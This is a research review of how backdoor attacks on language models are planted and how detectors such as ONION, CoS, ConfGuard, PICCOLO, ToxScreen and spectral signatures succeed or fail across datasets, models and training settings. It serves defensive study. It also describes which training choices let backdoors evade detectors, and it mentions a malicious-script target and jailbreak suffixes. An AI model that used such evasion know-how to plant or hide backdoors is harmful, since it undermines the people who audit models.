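This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose two demonstrations also lacked a connecting step but achieved an ASR of 100% with GPT-4 on CSQA. Xiang and colleagues report 6.5% for the same model and benchmark. The main reason for the difference is probably that Li and colleagues' attacker also stated the rule in words, so the model didn't have to infer it from examples. The targets differed too. Li and colleagues' attacker always wanted option C, while the BadChain target was the letter after the correct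 one, which the model can find only by solving the question first. Both attacks used a handful of demonstrations, so the number of demonstrations would not explain the difference in ASR.

Rearranging the demonstrations can also weaken a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues tested two defences of this kind. The first kept every demonstration but shuffled the reasoning steps inside each one, which reduced the ASR from 97% to 38% on GSM8K with GPT-4. The second shuffled all the words in the reasoning. It reduced the ASR to 0.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 91% to 54%. They conclude that neither defence is effective. This is fair for arithmetic, but on CSQA shuffling the words reduced the ASR from 99.6% to 5.3%, while accuracy fell only from 86% to 82%. Like defensive demonstrations, shuffling corrects answers without identifying triggered inputs.

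Li and colleagues ran one small test on MMLU of how CoS itself performs when the attacker's demonstrations change. They gave GPT-4 a triggered example with CoS-style reasoning that ended in option C, and recall was 82% instead of 86%, a difference that could easily be chance. The example also imitated honest reasoning poorly, because it argued that option D fitted the question and then chose C, which is the kind of contradiction that CoS flags. More consistent demonstrations might have hidden the attack better.

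### Changing number and selection together

Most of these experiments varied either the number or the content of the demonstrations. Mo and colleagues varied both when testing virtual prompt injection, a backdoor whose trigger is a topic. One poisoned version of Llama 2 7B wrote negatively about Joe Biden and another about OpenAI. An unaltered Llama 2 wrote the defensive demonstrations, which were neutral answers about a related subject, Donald Trump or DeepMind. The table gives the share of negative replies on the trigger topic, so lower is better.

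| Demonstrations | Joe Biden | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 81% |
| 1 random | 41% | 57% |
| 5 random | 38% | 55% |
| 1 similar | 41% | 72% |
| 5 similar | 35% | 64% |
| None, unaltered model | 1% | 6% |

Going from one demonstration to five always helped, but only by 1 to 7 points. For the Biden model, similar examples did better than random ones by at most 3 points. For the OpenAI model, random examples did better by 15 points with one demonstration and 9 points with five. A team that tested only the Biden model would have recommended similar examples, which did worse on the OpenAI model.

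The evidence that the content of demonstrations matters is stronger than the evidence that their number does. Changing the content has moved recall by 76 points in CoS and the attack success rate by more than 90 points in BadChain, far more than sampling error could produce. For defenders, adding demonstrations beyond the first has had small or moderate effects, and in CoS the test could not distinguish these effects from chance. The number matters more to attackers because it also determines how many clean examples remain in the prompt. All these figures come from models now several generations old, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current models.

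## How the source dataset changes what a detector finds

In the tests described so far, most teams kept the questions fixed and changed the prompt around them. A detector's results can change just as much when the questions come from a different dataset, even if the trigger stays the same. Researchers have offered four explanations: the dataset's vocabulary, the task's difficulty, the answer format, and overlap with the text the model was originally trained on.

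### Vocabulary: how ONION works

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) removes suspicious words from an input before it reaches the model under attack. A trigger such as "cf" rarely fits the sentence around it, so a language model can predict the sentence better without it. ONION measures this with GPT-2, a small and now old language model.

ONION measures perplexity, which for a text of m words equals P^(−1/m), where P is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to the whole text. If GPT-2 gave every word a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. ONION computes the perplexity of the full text, p₀, then deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity of the remaining text, pᵢ. The suspicion score of word i is fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ, and ONION removes every word whose score is above a threshold.

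Qi and colleagues give the example "I really love cf this 3D movie". The perplexities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Deleted word | Perplexity | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | – |
| really | 520 | −20 |
| cf | 120 | 380 |
| 3D | 470 | 30 |

With a threshold of 100, ONION removes only "cf". With a threshold of 0, it also removes "3D".

Unusual but innocent words can score as high as triggers in ONION, which removes words that score above a threshold. In the ONION paper's examples from SST-2, the trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in one film review and "soccer" scored 86.90 in a clean one, so no single threshold would remove "mb" and keep "soccer". With rare words as triggers and the older language model BERT as the victim, ONION removed 76% of the triggers in SST-2, but it also removed at least one word from 29% of the clean reviews. The normal words it removed were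 mostly rare.

Length should matter too, because perplexity is an average over all the words. Suppose that a typical word has a probability of 1 in 50, that "cf" is 1,000 times less likely, and that "cf" doesn't affect the probabilities of the words after it. In a ten-word sentence, "cf" raises the perplexity from 50 to about 100, for a score of 50. In a 100-word question, it raises the perplexity only to about 53.6, for a score of 3.6. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, ran ONION with a threshold of 5, which would miss "cf" in the long question. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) used a threshold of 0, which would catch it but also remove more normal words.

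### One trigger, six datasets

Li and colleagues tested CoS and a baseline, ONION, on the same datasets. The table shows their results for GPT-4, always with "cf" at the start of the question. ARC contains science exam questions, and AG News contains news articles sorted into four topics.

| Dataset | ONION TPR | ONION FPR | CoS TPR | CoS FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42% | 20% | 86% | 19% |
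| CSQA | 92% | 22% | 92% | 16% |
| ARC | 51% | 5% | 95% | 3% |
| AQuA | 16% | 39% | 91% | 57% |
| SST-2 | 24% | 9% | 91% | 6% |
| AG News | 22% | 6% | 85% | 9% |

ONION's recall ranges from 16% to 92%, while CoS's stays between 85% and 95%. A comparison on CSQA alone would have shown no difference.

Li and colleagues suggest that ONION struggles with specialist terms, such as those in science, because it mistakes them for triggers. The ARC results don't fit this explanation well. ARC consists entirely of science questions, yet ONION had a higher recall and a lower false positive rate there than on MMLU with all four victim models. On CSQA, which tests everyday knowledge, it still flagged between 22% and 29% of clean questions. Qi and colleagues showed that vocabulary affects which words ONION removes, but none of these papers tested whether it explains the differences between datasets. Testing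 this would require rewriting the same questions in plainer words.

ONION did best on Letter, the task of joining the last letters of several words. It caught every triggered input with both GPT-4o and Gemini and raised no false alarms. Li and colleagues attribute this to the short, common words in the task. They used their own version of BadChain as the attack, so the 100% detection rate isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table.

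The arithmetic benchmark GSM8K is a closer comparison because Li and colleagues used the same kind of attack there. With "cf" as the trigger and GPT-4o as the victim, ONION caught 100% of triggered inputs on Letter and 43% on GSM8K. When the trigger was the sentence "I watched this 3D movie", the order reversed, with 29% caught on Letter and 78% on GSM8K. ONION's detection rate depends on how the trigger and the surrounding text combine.

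*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested ONION against one attack on three datasets. At a false positive rate of about 5%, ONION caught roughly 51% of the poisoned samples in AG News, 52% in TREC and 10% in Alpaca, a set of instructions for chat models.

### The odd result on CSQA

ONION's recall on CSQA was 92% with GPT-4, 53% with Llama 3, 35% with Gemini and 32% with GPT-3.5. This is strange because ONION filters with GPT-2, which removes the same words whichever model answers afterwards, given the same questions and threshold.

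The scoring could account for some of the spread. Li and colleagues count an input as detected if the model's answer changes after filtering. Removing "cf" doesn't change the answer if the model ignored the trigger, or if it chooses option C by mistake even without the trigger. Both happen more often with weaker models.

We can use their other results to check how much this explains. GPT-4 chose C for every triggered question, so its answer should change only if ONION removed "cf". ONION must therefore have removed "cf" from at least 92% of the questions. For another victim model, the expected recall is at least 92% minus both the share of questions on which the attack failed and the share on which the model wrongly chooses C anyway.

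| Victim model | ASR | Wrongly chooses C without "cf" | Lowest expected recall | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 94.5% | 3.5% | 83% | 53% |
| Gemini | 97.5% | 5.5% | 84% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.8% | 12.3% | 59% | 32% |

The calculation is rough because it assumes that all four models received similar questions and that removing other words doesn't push many answers towards C. Even so, the scoring explains at most part of the gap for GPT-3.5 and very little for Gemini. Sampling error is far too small to explain the rest.

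ONION's 92% recall for GPT-4 on CSQA is probably the result that needs explaining. On ARC, its recall for the four victim models is between 45% and 51%, about what one would expect from a shared filter. Li and colleagues don't report their thresholds, so they may have used a different one for GPT-4 on CSQA. The 92% could also be a copying error, because CoS has the same figure in the same row of their results. Until someone reruns the test, the 92% is weak evidence that CSQA suits ONION.

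Scoring the input directly would avoid the problem. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) scores each input by the size of the perplexity change, so the score doesn't depend on the victim model's answer.

### Task difficulty: why AQuA causes false alarms

With GPT-4, CoS caught 91% of triggered AQuA questions, the same share as on SST-2, but it also flagged 57% of the clean ones. If one question in ten contained a trigger, 1,000 questions would produce 91 correct detections and 513 false alarms, a precision of 15%. On ARC, the same calculation gives 95 correct detections and 27 false alarms, a precision of 78%. With Gemini, CoS barely distinguished the two groups on AQuA, flagging 81% of triggered questions and 77% of clean ones.

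AQuA consists of algebra problems with five options. A model's first answer may easily change once it works through the problem, and that change is enough for CoS to flag the question. The other detectors also flagged clean AQuA questions with GPT-4: the three plain reasoning prompts flagged between 56% and 60% of them, and ONION flagged 39%.

On AQuA, ONION flagged fewer triggered questions than clean ones with all four victim models. This can happen because the scoring depends on whether a model's answer changes after filtering. If the filter leaves "cf" in place, a compromised model keeps answering C. A clean model that has no strongly preferred answer may give a different one when the filter removes a word, or just through random sampling. Li and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 1, so the same question could receive different answers on two attempts.

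They attribute the false alarms of the reasoning-based methods largely to hallucination. The models, they say, are weak at mathematics and often abandon the structured reasoning in the CoS demonstration to write irrelevant steps. This is plausible, and GPT-4's errors are consistent with it. When no trigger was present, GPT-4 wrongly chose option C for 12% of AQuA questions, compared with 2% or 3% on MMLU, CSQA and ARC. But Llama 3 did so for only 1.5% of AQuA questions, and CoS still flagged 64% of its clean inputs. Llama 3 may have chosen other wrong options, which this measure doesn't count.

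Li and colleagues didn't vary difficulty on its own. They could have asked each clean question twice without a detector and counted how often the answer changed, which would show how many false alarms come from unstable answers. Comparing easy and hard problems within AQuA would also help. CoS flagged only 1% of clean questions in GSM8K, which also contains mathematics, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty because the problems are simpler and the judge also didn't compare answers on tasks of this kind.

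### Answer format: how ConfGuard works

ConfGuard, a detector by Wang and colleagues, tracks a language model's confidence as it writes. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and ConfGuard records the highest one. It raises an alarm when this probability stays above 0.99 for more than ten tokens in a row.

The method depends on repetition in the training data. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 samples with one target sentence and trains for three epochs (passes through the data), the model is trained on that sentence 3,000 times but on each clean sample only three times. The model therefore learns to reproduce the target with almost complete certainty, a pattern that Wang and colleagues call "sequence lock". Ordinary text, by contrast, usually contains points where several continuations are plausible.

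Li and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three models with three datasets. SIQA contains multiple-choice questions about social situations, and UltraChat contains general conversations. The third, which they call CSQA, is apparently CommonsenseQA, although their reference list cites a different dataset with the same abbreviation. In the main experiment, the attacker's target output was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. The false positive rates below are averages over five triggers.

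| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 9.4% | 3.8% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 5.3% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.4% | 6.0% | 18.6% |

Average recall was at least 94% in every case, but it was lowest on CommonsenseQA for all three models. Dataset size and training time may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues trained for two epochs on CommonsenseQA, three on SIQA and five on UltraChat. By their formula, the target appeared during training about 1,900 times with CommonsenseQA, 10,000 times with SIQA and 4,000 times with UltraChat.

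The answer formats also differed, because Wang and colleagues trained the models to reply "The answer is" followed by the option for the multiple-choice datasets but kept UltraChat's original replies. They suggest that UltraChat's variety of tasks produces more points of uncertainty and therefore fewer false alarms. In their full results, which add two other target sentences, UltraChat's false positive rate was steady but not always the lowest. It stayed between 3% and 7%, while SIQA's ranged from 0% to 47% and CommonsenseQA's from 0.1% to 60%.

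Nobody tested the effect of format separately, for example by training a model to answer the CommonsenseQA questions in free text. CommonsenseQA options are typically a word or two, such as "bank" or "department store", so a reply in the trained format is usually too short to contain 11 tokens. Most false alarms on that dataset must therefore come from replies that continued past the answer or departed from the format. Some of these replies could be incomplete copies of the attacker's target, because Wang and colleagues count an input as backdoored only if the output contains the whole target.

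### A backdoor that fires without its trigger

In the same paper, the dataset has a larger effect on ONION's results, and the cause is easier to trace. Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama with rare words such as "cf" and "tq", then counted a detection if filtering the input changed the output from malicious to harmless. The table shows ONION's recall for each of their three targets: a recommended web link, a piece of hidden web-page code and the malicious script.

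| Target | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web link | 21% | 55% | 58% |
| Web-page code | 66% | 58% | 9% |
| Script | 4% | 54% | 3% |

In the main experiment, which used only the script as the target, ONION seems to work on conversations and fail on multiple-choice questions. Results with the other targets contradict this. Changing the target shouldn't affect which words ONION removes, because the target is part of the output, which ONION doesn't process.

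One possible explanation is that the model produced the malicious script on CommonsenseQA even without a trigger. Four of the reported false positive rates for the script are 6.89%, 13.79%, 34.48% and 51.72%, which correspond to 2, 4, 10 and 15 out of 29, but the test set had 1,221 questions without a trigger. If only 29 of those counted as clean, the model must have produced the script for nearly all the others. Removing "cf" would then make no difference, and ONION's recall would be close to zero however well it found the trigger.

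With the web link as the target, ONION had a recall of 58% on CommonsenseQA and a false positive rate of 0.21%, which requires at least about 450 clean inputs. This fits the explanation, but the counts are inferred from percentages, and the rate for one other baseline doesn't fit a total of 29. If the inference is right, the low recall reflects a badly planted backdoor and is very little evidence of how the vocabulary or format of CommonsenseQA affects detection.

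### Overlap with pretraining data

Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation for Qwen's false positive rate of 18.6% on CommonsenseQA. They suspect that Qwen had already been trained on the dataset, or on something similar, which made it unusually confident about clean questions. This is a conjecture, since they didn't search Qwen's training data or compare familiar questions with new ones.

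Several of the paper's results suggest that earlier exposure to the questions doesn't fully explain Qwen's false positives on CommonsenseQA. The false positive rate ranged from 3% to 60% depending on the trigger and target. Every run started from the same pretrained model, so earlier exposure can't explain that variation. High rates also occurred elsewhere. DeepSeek's rate on SIQA was 47% with rare-word triggers and the web link as the target. And if Qwen simply gave familiar answers in the short format it was trained on, greater confidence wouldn't produce a run of tokens long enough to set off the alarm.

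Wang and colleagues tested a related idea, whether ConfGuard raises more false alarms on questions from the model's fine-tuning data. They ran it on 2,000 training samples with Llama. On CommonsenseQA, the average false positive rates for the three targets were 9.0%, 1.9% and 2.2%, compared with 6.5%, 2.1% and 7.8% on test questions. The rates on SIQA and UltraChat were similar for training and test questions. Fine-tuning on a question therefore didn't consistently increase false alarms. The test didn't include Qwen, and it doesn't rule out an effect of pretraining, when popular benchmark questions may appear many more times. A direct test would compare Qwen's false positive rate on CommonsenseQA with its rate on new questions of the same style and difficulty, written after Qwen's training ended.

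## How the backdoor is planted: trigger, poisoning rate and training

Two teams can use the same dataset and trigger and still produce different backdoors if one poisons more of the data or trains its models for longer. These choices matter most for detectors that judge whole models, because they look for traces left by training. Yan and colleagues tested three such detectors on backdoors planted with different amounts of training. In one comparison, the meta classifier went from catching 100% of the backdoored models to catching 0%.

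### Trigger inversion and meta classifiers

PICCOLO and a second detector, DBS, both use trigger inversion. For each label that could be the attacker's target, the detector searches for a string t that minimises

L = E[CrossEntropy(M(x ⊕ t), y_target)]

Here M is the model, x ⊕ t is a clean input joined to the string, and E is the average over clean inputs whose true label is not the target. Cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the target label, so L is close to 0 if the string makes the model almost certain of the target.

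The detector can't change a word gradually, so it works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. It adjusts these numbers in small steps to lower the loss. The result can be a blend of many tokens that matches no real text. DBS adjusts a "temperature" during the search to push the blend towards single tokens, while PICCOLO searches for whole words. A model looks suspicious if the search ends with a low loss and a string with a high ASR.

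To build the meta classifier, Yan and colleagues trained 100 models, half of them backdoored, and recorded the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of the weights in each layer. They then trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, to separate the backdoored models from the clean ones using these statistics. The 100 models used TrojAI's default training settings, so the classifier learned to recognize backdoors trained under those settings.

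On TrojAI's sentiment models, where PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models and the meta classifier 69%, DBS also caught 69%.

### Three training intensities

Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa-Base, an older language model. They used two datasets, the film reviews of SST-2 and the hate-speech dataset HSOL, and three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a natural sentence and an unusual sentence structure. They planted each backdoor at three intensities:

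- Moderate: a poisoning rate of 3% and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 1 × 10⁻⁵. Training stopped once the ASR reached 70%.
- Conservative: a poisoning rate of 0.5% and half the learning rate, with the same stopping rule.
- Aggressive: a poisoning rate of 3%, five times the moderate learning rate, and 200 passes through the data.

All the backdoors worked, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of at least 74% in every setting and clean accuracy within 2 points of an unaltered model's. The table shows the percentage of backdoored models that each detector caught, in the order moderate / conservative / aggressive.

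| Dataset and trigger | DBS | PICCOLO | Meta classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL, word | 100 / 100 / 90 | 95 / 50 / 100 | 100 / 60 / 0 |
| HSOL, sentence | 90 / 55 / 33 | 45 / 35 / 13 | 100 / 95 / 0 |
| HSOL, structure | 80 / 15 / 7 | 45 / 35 / 47 | 100 / 90 / 0 |
| SST-2, word | 90 / 50 / 66 | 5 / 0 / 93 | 5 / 40 / 33 |
| SST-2, sentence | 65 / 30 / 7 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 85 / 33 |
| SST-2, structure | 25 / 30 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 45 / 95 / 33 |

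PICCOLO caught almost none of the moderately trained SST-2 models, although it caught 81% of the TrojAI models, which also classified sentiment. It caught 93% of the aggressively trained SST-2 models that had a word trigger. The ASR had risen from 78% to 100%, and the stronger backdoor may have made these models easier to detect. But a strong backdoor was not enough, because PICCOLO caught no sentence-trigger models on SST-2 even when the ASR was 90% or more.

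Yan and colleagues report that both conservative and aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 settings. In their figures, each intensity lowered recall in 12 settings, but not the same 12. Recall fell under both intensities in only nine settings, and in two others it was already zero and could not fall. In some cases recall rose. For example, the meta classifier's recall rose from 45% to 95% on SST-2 with the sentence-structure trigger and conservative training.

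The evidence is stronger for aggressive training, where seven of the 12 drops were larger than 50 points. Under conservative training, six of the 12 drops were 15 points or smaller. Chance could easily produce drops of that size if each setting had only 20 models, which would fit the fact that the moderate and conservative percentages are all multiples of 5.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the poisoning rate, because conservative training lowered it together with the learning rate and aggressive training left it unchanged. The experiment does show that a benchmark score depends on how the benchmark's designers trained their models. TrojAI's designers drew learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ and poisoning rates from 1% to 10%, and neither the conservative nor the aggressive settings fall within both ranges.

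### Why the detectors failed

To explain why trigger inversion failed, Yan and colleagues plotted the loss L around the true trigger for models with a sentence trigger. (They identify these as HSOL models in the text but as SST-2 models in the caption.) After moderate training, the loss sloped down towards the true trigger and was about 0.6 there, so a search that follows the slope could find it. After conservative training, there was still a slope, but the loss at the trigger was about 5.0, so a detector could find the right string and then reject it because the loss was too high. After aggressive training, the loss surface around the trigger gave the search almost no direction to follow. They had expected long training to make the model respond only to the exact trigger.

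An average loss of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with the stopping rule. If the trigger works on 70% of inputs in a task with two labels, the model gives the target label a probability above 0.5 on each of those inputs, so the loss on each is below −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. For the average to be 5.0, the other 30% would need an average loss of at least 15, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 3 million for the target label. That seems improbable for a lightly trained model. The plot may show a loss computed differently, for example with the trigger in a different position than in training.

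The explanation for aggressive training fits the sentence triggers better than the word triggers, because DBS and PICCOLO still detected most of the word triggers. Yan and colleagues suggest that DBS did well on HSOL's word triggers at every training intensity because a single rare word is easy to reconstruct. The other triggers contain common words that also occur in clean text.

Yan and colleagues plotted the weight statistics for the meta classifier. The aggressively trained models lay far from the backdoored models used to train the classifier, while the conservatively trained ones lay close to the moderately trained ones. This explains the 0% detection rate on HSOL but not the fall from 100% to 60% with a word trigger and conservative training. On SST-2, the classifier caught 33% of the aggressively trained models with each of the three triggers, which suggests that detection depended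 more on how the models were trained than on the trigger. Yan and colleagues propose adding aggressively trained models to the classifier's training set but did not test this. The added models would have to include clean ones, or the classifier might learn to recognise long training instead of backdoors.

### The same attack on other models

The detectors' ranking also depended on the victim model. The next table uses the sentence trigger on HSOL throughout and lists the percentages in the same order as before.

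| Victim model | DBS | PICCOLO | Meta classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base | 90 / 55 / 33 | 45 / 35 / 13 | 100 / 95 / 0 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 44 / 21 / 47 | 62 / 37 / 57 | 100 / 89 / 0 |
| Electra-Base | 55 / 17 / 48 | 100 / 22 / 20 | 35 / 0 / 0 |

With moderate training, the meta classifier beat PICCOLO by 55 points on RoBERTa-Base and lost to it by 65 points on Electra-Base. If one paper tested only RoBERTa-Base and another only Electra-Base, they would disagree about which detector is better, even with correct measurements.

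Yan and colleagues also tested the meta classifier on Llama 3.2 1B, a small generative model, with the word trigger on SST-2. It caught 77% of the backdoored models after moderate training, 17% after conservative training and 7% after aggressive training. On RoBERTa-Base, with the same dataset and trigger, it caught 5%, 40% and 33% respectively. Moderate training therefore gave the highest detection rate on Llama and the lowest on RoBERTa.

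Finally, they tried a clean-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to samples that already have the target label, without changing any labels. With the sentence trigger on HSOL and moderate training, PICCOLO caught 75% of these models, compared with 45% in the ordinary attack, while the meta classifier's recall fell from 100% to 70%. Clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned data, so these models had a poisoning rate of 10% instead of 3%. Either the type of attack or the higher poisoning rate could therefore explain the different results.

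### ToxScreen: recognising a trigger in a list

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, covers a wider range of backdoors in chat models. It includes about 800 backdoored models, built from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, or write negatively, either in general or about one person. The triggers include the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", names related to Joe Biden and a style of slang. The poisoning rate was 1%, 5% or 10%. For every configuration, Hughes and colleagues also trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned samples.

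The same recipe planted stronger backdoors in some models than in others. For negative writing, the strongest backdoor had an ASR of 85% on Qwen3-4B but only 5% on OLMo-3-7B and 8% on Llama-3.3-70B. A model with an ASR of 5% barely has a backdoor to detect, so a detector's recall means little without the ASR of the models it was tested on.

The defender in these tests knows which behaviour to look for and has the model's weights, but no training data or clean version of the model. The simplest method, token look-up, inserts each of about 24,000 candidate triggers into about 150 prompts and ranks them by attack success rate (ASR). The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Hughes and colleagues conclude that look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective.

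"Recovers" overstates the result, because the candidate pool was built to include the planted trigger. The other candidates were random tokens, and each candidate was inserted where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment therefore tests whether a defender would recognise the trigger if it were among the candidates, but not whether it would be among them. A random pool of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, about the size of Llama 3's, would have only a 19% chance of containing a given token. A defender could scan the whole vocabulary for a one-token trigger, but a two-token trigger could be any of about 16 billion pairs.

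Look-up sometimes failed even when the trigger was in the pool, because many other tokens also worked. On one backdoored safety classifier made from Qwen3-4B, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates also changed the label from unsafe to safe, so its rank did not distinguish it from them. In two other cases the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model that so many inputs can mislead is suspicious even if the defender never identifies the trigger.

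They also tried gradient-based prompt search, which builds a string step by step instead of choosing from a list of candidates. One version adjusted a five-token suffix until the model was likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". The search never recovered the trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Many participants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge had a similar problem. The comparison with look-up is uneven, however, because only look-up was given a list that included the trigger.

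Hughes and colleagues used a measure of curvature to separate triggers from jailbreaks. B is the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, θ the weights and x the input. The matrix M = ∂²B/∂θ∂x describes how a small change in the input alters the signal's dependence on the weights, and σ₁ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. For each candidate, they divided σ₁ with the candidate in the prompt by σ₁ without it. This ratio was usually lower for planted triggers than for jailbreaks, so keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and almost none of the triggers. However, the description of the method gives a cut-off of 0.70. If they chose 0.80 after looking at these models, it may separate triggers from jailbreaks less well on new models.

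When a trigger is based on meaning, related phrases that the attacker never planted can also activate the backdoor. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained to respond to names for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with ASRs of up to 97%. A defender who found that "Barack Obama" works as a trigger would still have good reason to reject the model.

ToxScreen can't yet show how the poisoning rate affects detection, because most of the models had a rate of 10% and the paper doesn't give separate detection results for each rate.

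### A more pessimistic abstract

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an abstract from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but that none reliably reveals the backdoors. This seems to contradict ToxScreen.

A post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues on the forum LessWrong summarises a forthcoming paper for an ICML workshop. It has the same five contributors as ToxScreen and probably describes an earlier stage of that project. At that stage the team had a few hundred models and a pool of 12,000 random tokens plus a list of possible triggers. Gradient search recovered none of the triggers, and a scan that combined curvature with the refusal signal recovered 42%.

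The two versions disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Both report that gradient search finds jailbreaks instead of triggers, and ToxScreen's abstract also says that no method reliably uncovers every backdoor. The later paper includes more models and emphasizes the cases where look-up works more than the earlier one does. Counting the two as independent studies with opposite results would be a mistake.

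### More than one trigger

Attackers can also plant several triggers at once. An older study, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested how this affects the search for poisoned training samples in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. An influence function estimates how much a training sample z contributed to the model's response to a test input z′:

I(z′, z) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

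The gradients ∇L show how each example would change the weights, and H contains the second derivatives of the training loss. Computing H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a large model, so the experiment used three approximations, including one that omits H⁻¹. A defender who has seen one triggered response can rank the training examples by influence and inspect the highest-ranked ones.

The table shows how often the top-ranked sample contained the same trigger as the test input. Representation similarity is a simpler method that compares the model's internal representations of the sample and the test input. The last column gives the expected score for picking at random from the poisoned samples, assuming all triggers are equally common.

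| Trigger types | Influence functions | Representation similarity | Random poisoned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72–82% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 31–52% | 100% | 33% |
| 5 | 16–43% | 96–100% | 20% |

The paper concludes that influence functions detect backdoor data less well as the number of trigger types grows. But the scoring also becomes stricter, because a poisoned sample with a different trigger counts as an error, even though it would be a correct detection for someone cleaning a dataset. The last column shows that the stricter scoring alone could account for the whole decline.

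The same paper has a test that is closer to varying the poisoning rate, although its harmful samples had no trigger. When harmful samples made up half of the fine-tuning data, influence functions ranked a harmful sample first for 83–95% of test inputs. When they made up 8%, this fell to between 0.1% and 21%. Representation similarity ranked a harmful sample first for at least 96% of test inputs in both cases, but this measure ignores everything below the top-ranked sample. The share of all harmful samples that it placed near the top fell from 98% to 51% on Llama 2 and to 16% on Mistral.

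### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Attackers who fine-tune a model can change all its weights or use LoRA, which needs less compute and trains small matrices added to the original weights. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted the same backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B both ways. The trigger word "BadMagic" made the model comply with 95% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning and 73% after LoRA.

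Their best method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's, finds the main directions of change and converts these into a ranked list of 72,558 tokens. Since the backdoor stops the model from refusing requests, they looked for words such as "sorry" and "illegal" near the top of the list. The highest-ranked refusal word was seventh after full fine-tuning and first after LoRA, so the backdoor appears easier to detect when it is planted with LoRA.

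Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including the trigger, but always with refusals as the answers to harmful requests. With LoRA, the control ranked the refusal words as high as the backdoored model did, so the method had detected training on refusals rather than the backdoor. After full fine-tuning, the backdoored model ranked these words only slightly higher than its control did.

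The planting method mattered more in a search for the trigger itself. This search added each token to three clean prompts and measured how much the model's first word changed compared with the original model. "BadMagic" ranked second after full fine-tuning but 1,196th after LoRA. This may be partly because the LoRA backdoor was weaker, but the two versions also differed in learning rate, number of epochs and batch size. Each version was trained only once, so the comparison can't separate these effects.

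Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried the first step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which looks for the trigger in text leaked by the model. Their trigger, "BadMagic", ranked close to last with both planting methods, probably because it never appeared in the 2,000 texts they sampled. They had inserted it at random positions in the training prompts, and Hughes and colleagues note that the scanner assumes a fixed phrase at the start of every prompt. The trigger's position may therefore have contributed to the low rank, but it can't be the only reason, since a trigger placed at the start ranked only 2,950th.

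Backdoor data made up an unusually high share of the fine-tuning samples for all these models, between 20% and 50%. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that at lower proportions, the main directions of weight change would mostly reflect the legitimate training, which could hide the backdoor from their best method.

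## Settings inside the detector: the case of spectral signatures

Petrowitsch and colleagues searched for the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved a model's weights. Spectral signatures, an older and widely used detector, applies a similar idea to training data. It finds the directions in which a model's internal representations of the samples vary most and flags the samples that lie furthest along them. The defender then deletes those samples and retrains. Researchers testing the method on code models have reported recalls from 0% to 100%, and part of this spread comes from three settings the defender has to choose.

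### The algorithm

Tran, Li and Madry introduced spectral signatures for image classifiers in 2018. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, adapted it to models that suggest a name for a function from its code. Their version has six steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect dataset.
2. Record a representation R(x) of every sample x, which is a list of numbers taken from inside the model.
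3. Compute the mean representation R̄ and subtract it from each sample's representation.
4. Stack the results into a matrix with one row per sample, and compute its top k right singular vectors v₁, ..., vₖ. These are the k directions in which the samples vary most.
5. Score each sample by its squared projection onto those directions, s(x) = Σⱼ ((R(x) − R̄) · vⱼ)².
6. Remove the samples with the highest scores and retrain the model.

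The method relies on the trigger shifting the representations of poisoned samples in a common direction. If e is the poisoning rate and Δ is the distance between the average poisoned and average clean representation, the shift adds e(1 − e)Δ² to the variance in that direction. This is 0.09Δ² at a poisoning rate of 10%, about nine times as much as at 1%. When few samples are poisoned, the trigger's direction may not have the most variance, in which case a search with k = 1 will miss it. A larger k is more likely to include the trigger's direction, but it also adds directions in which clean code varies naturally.

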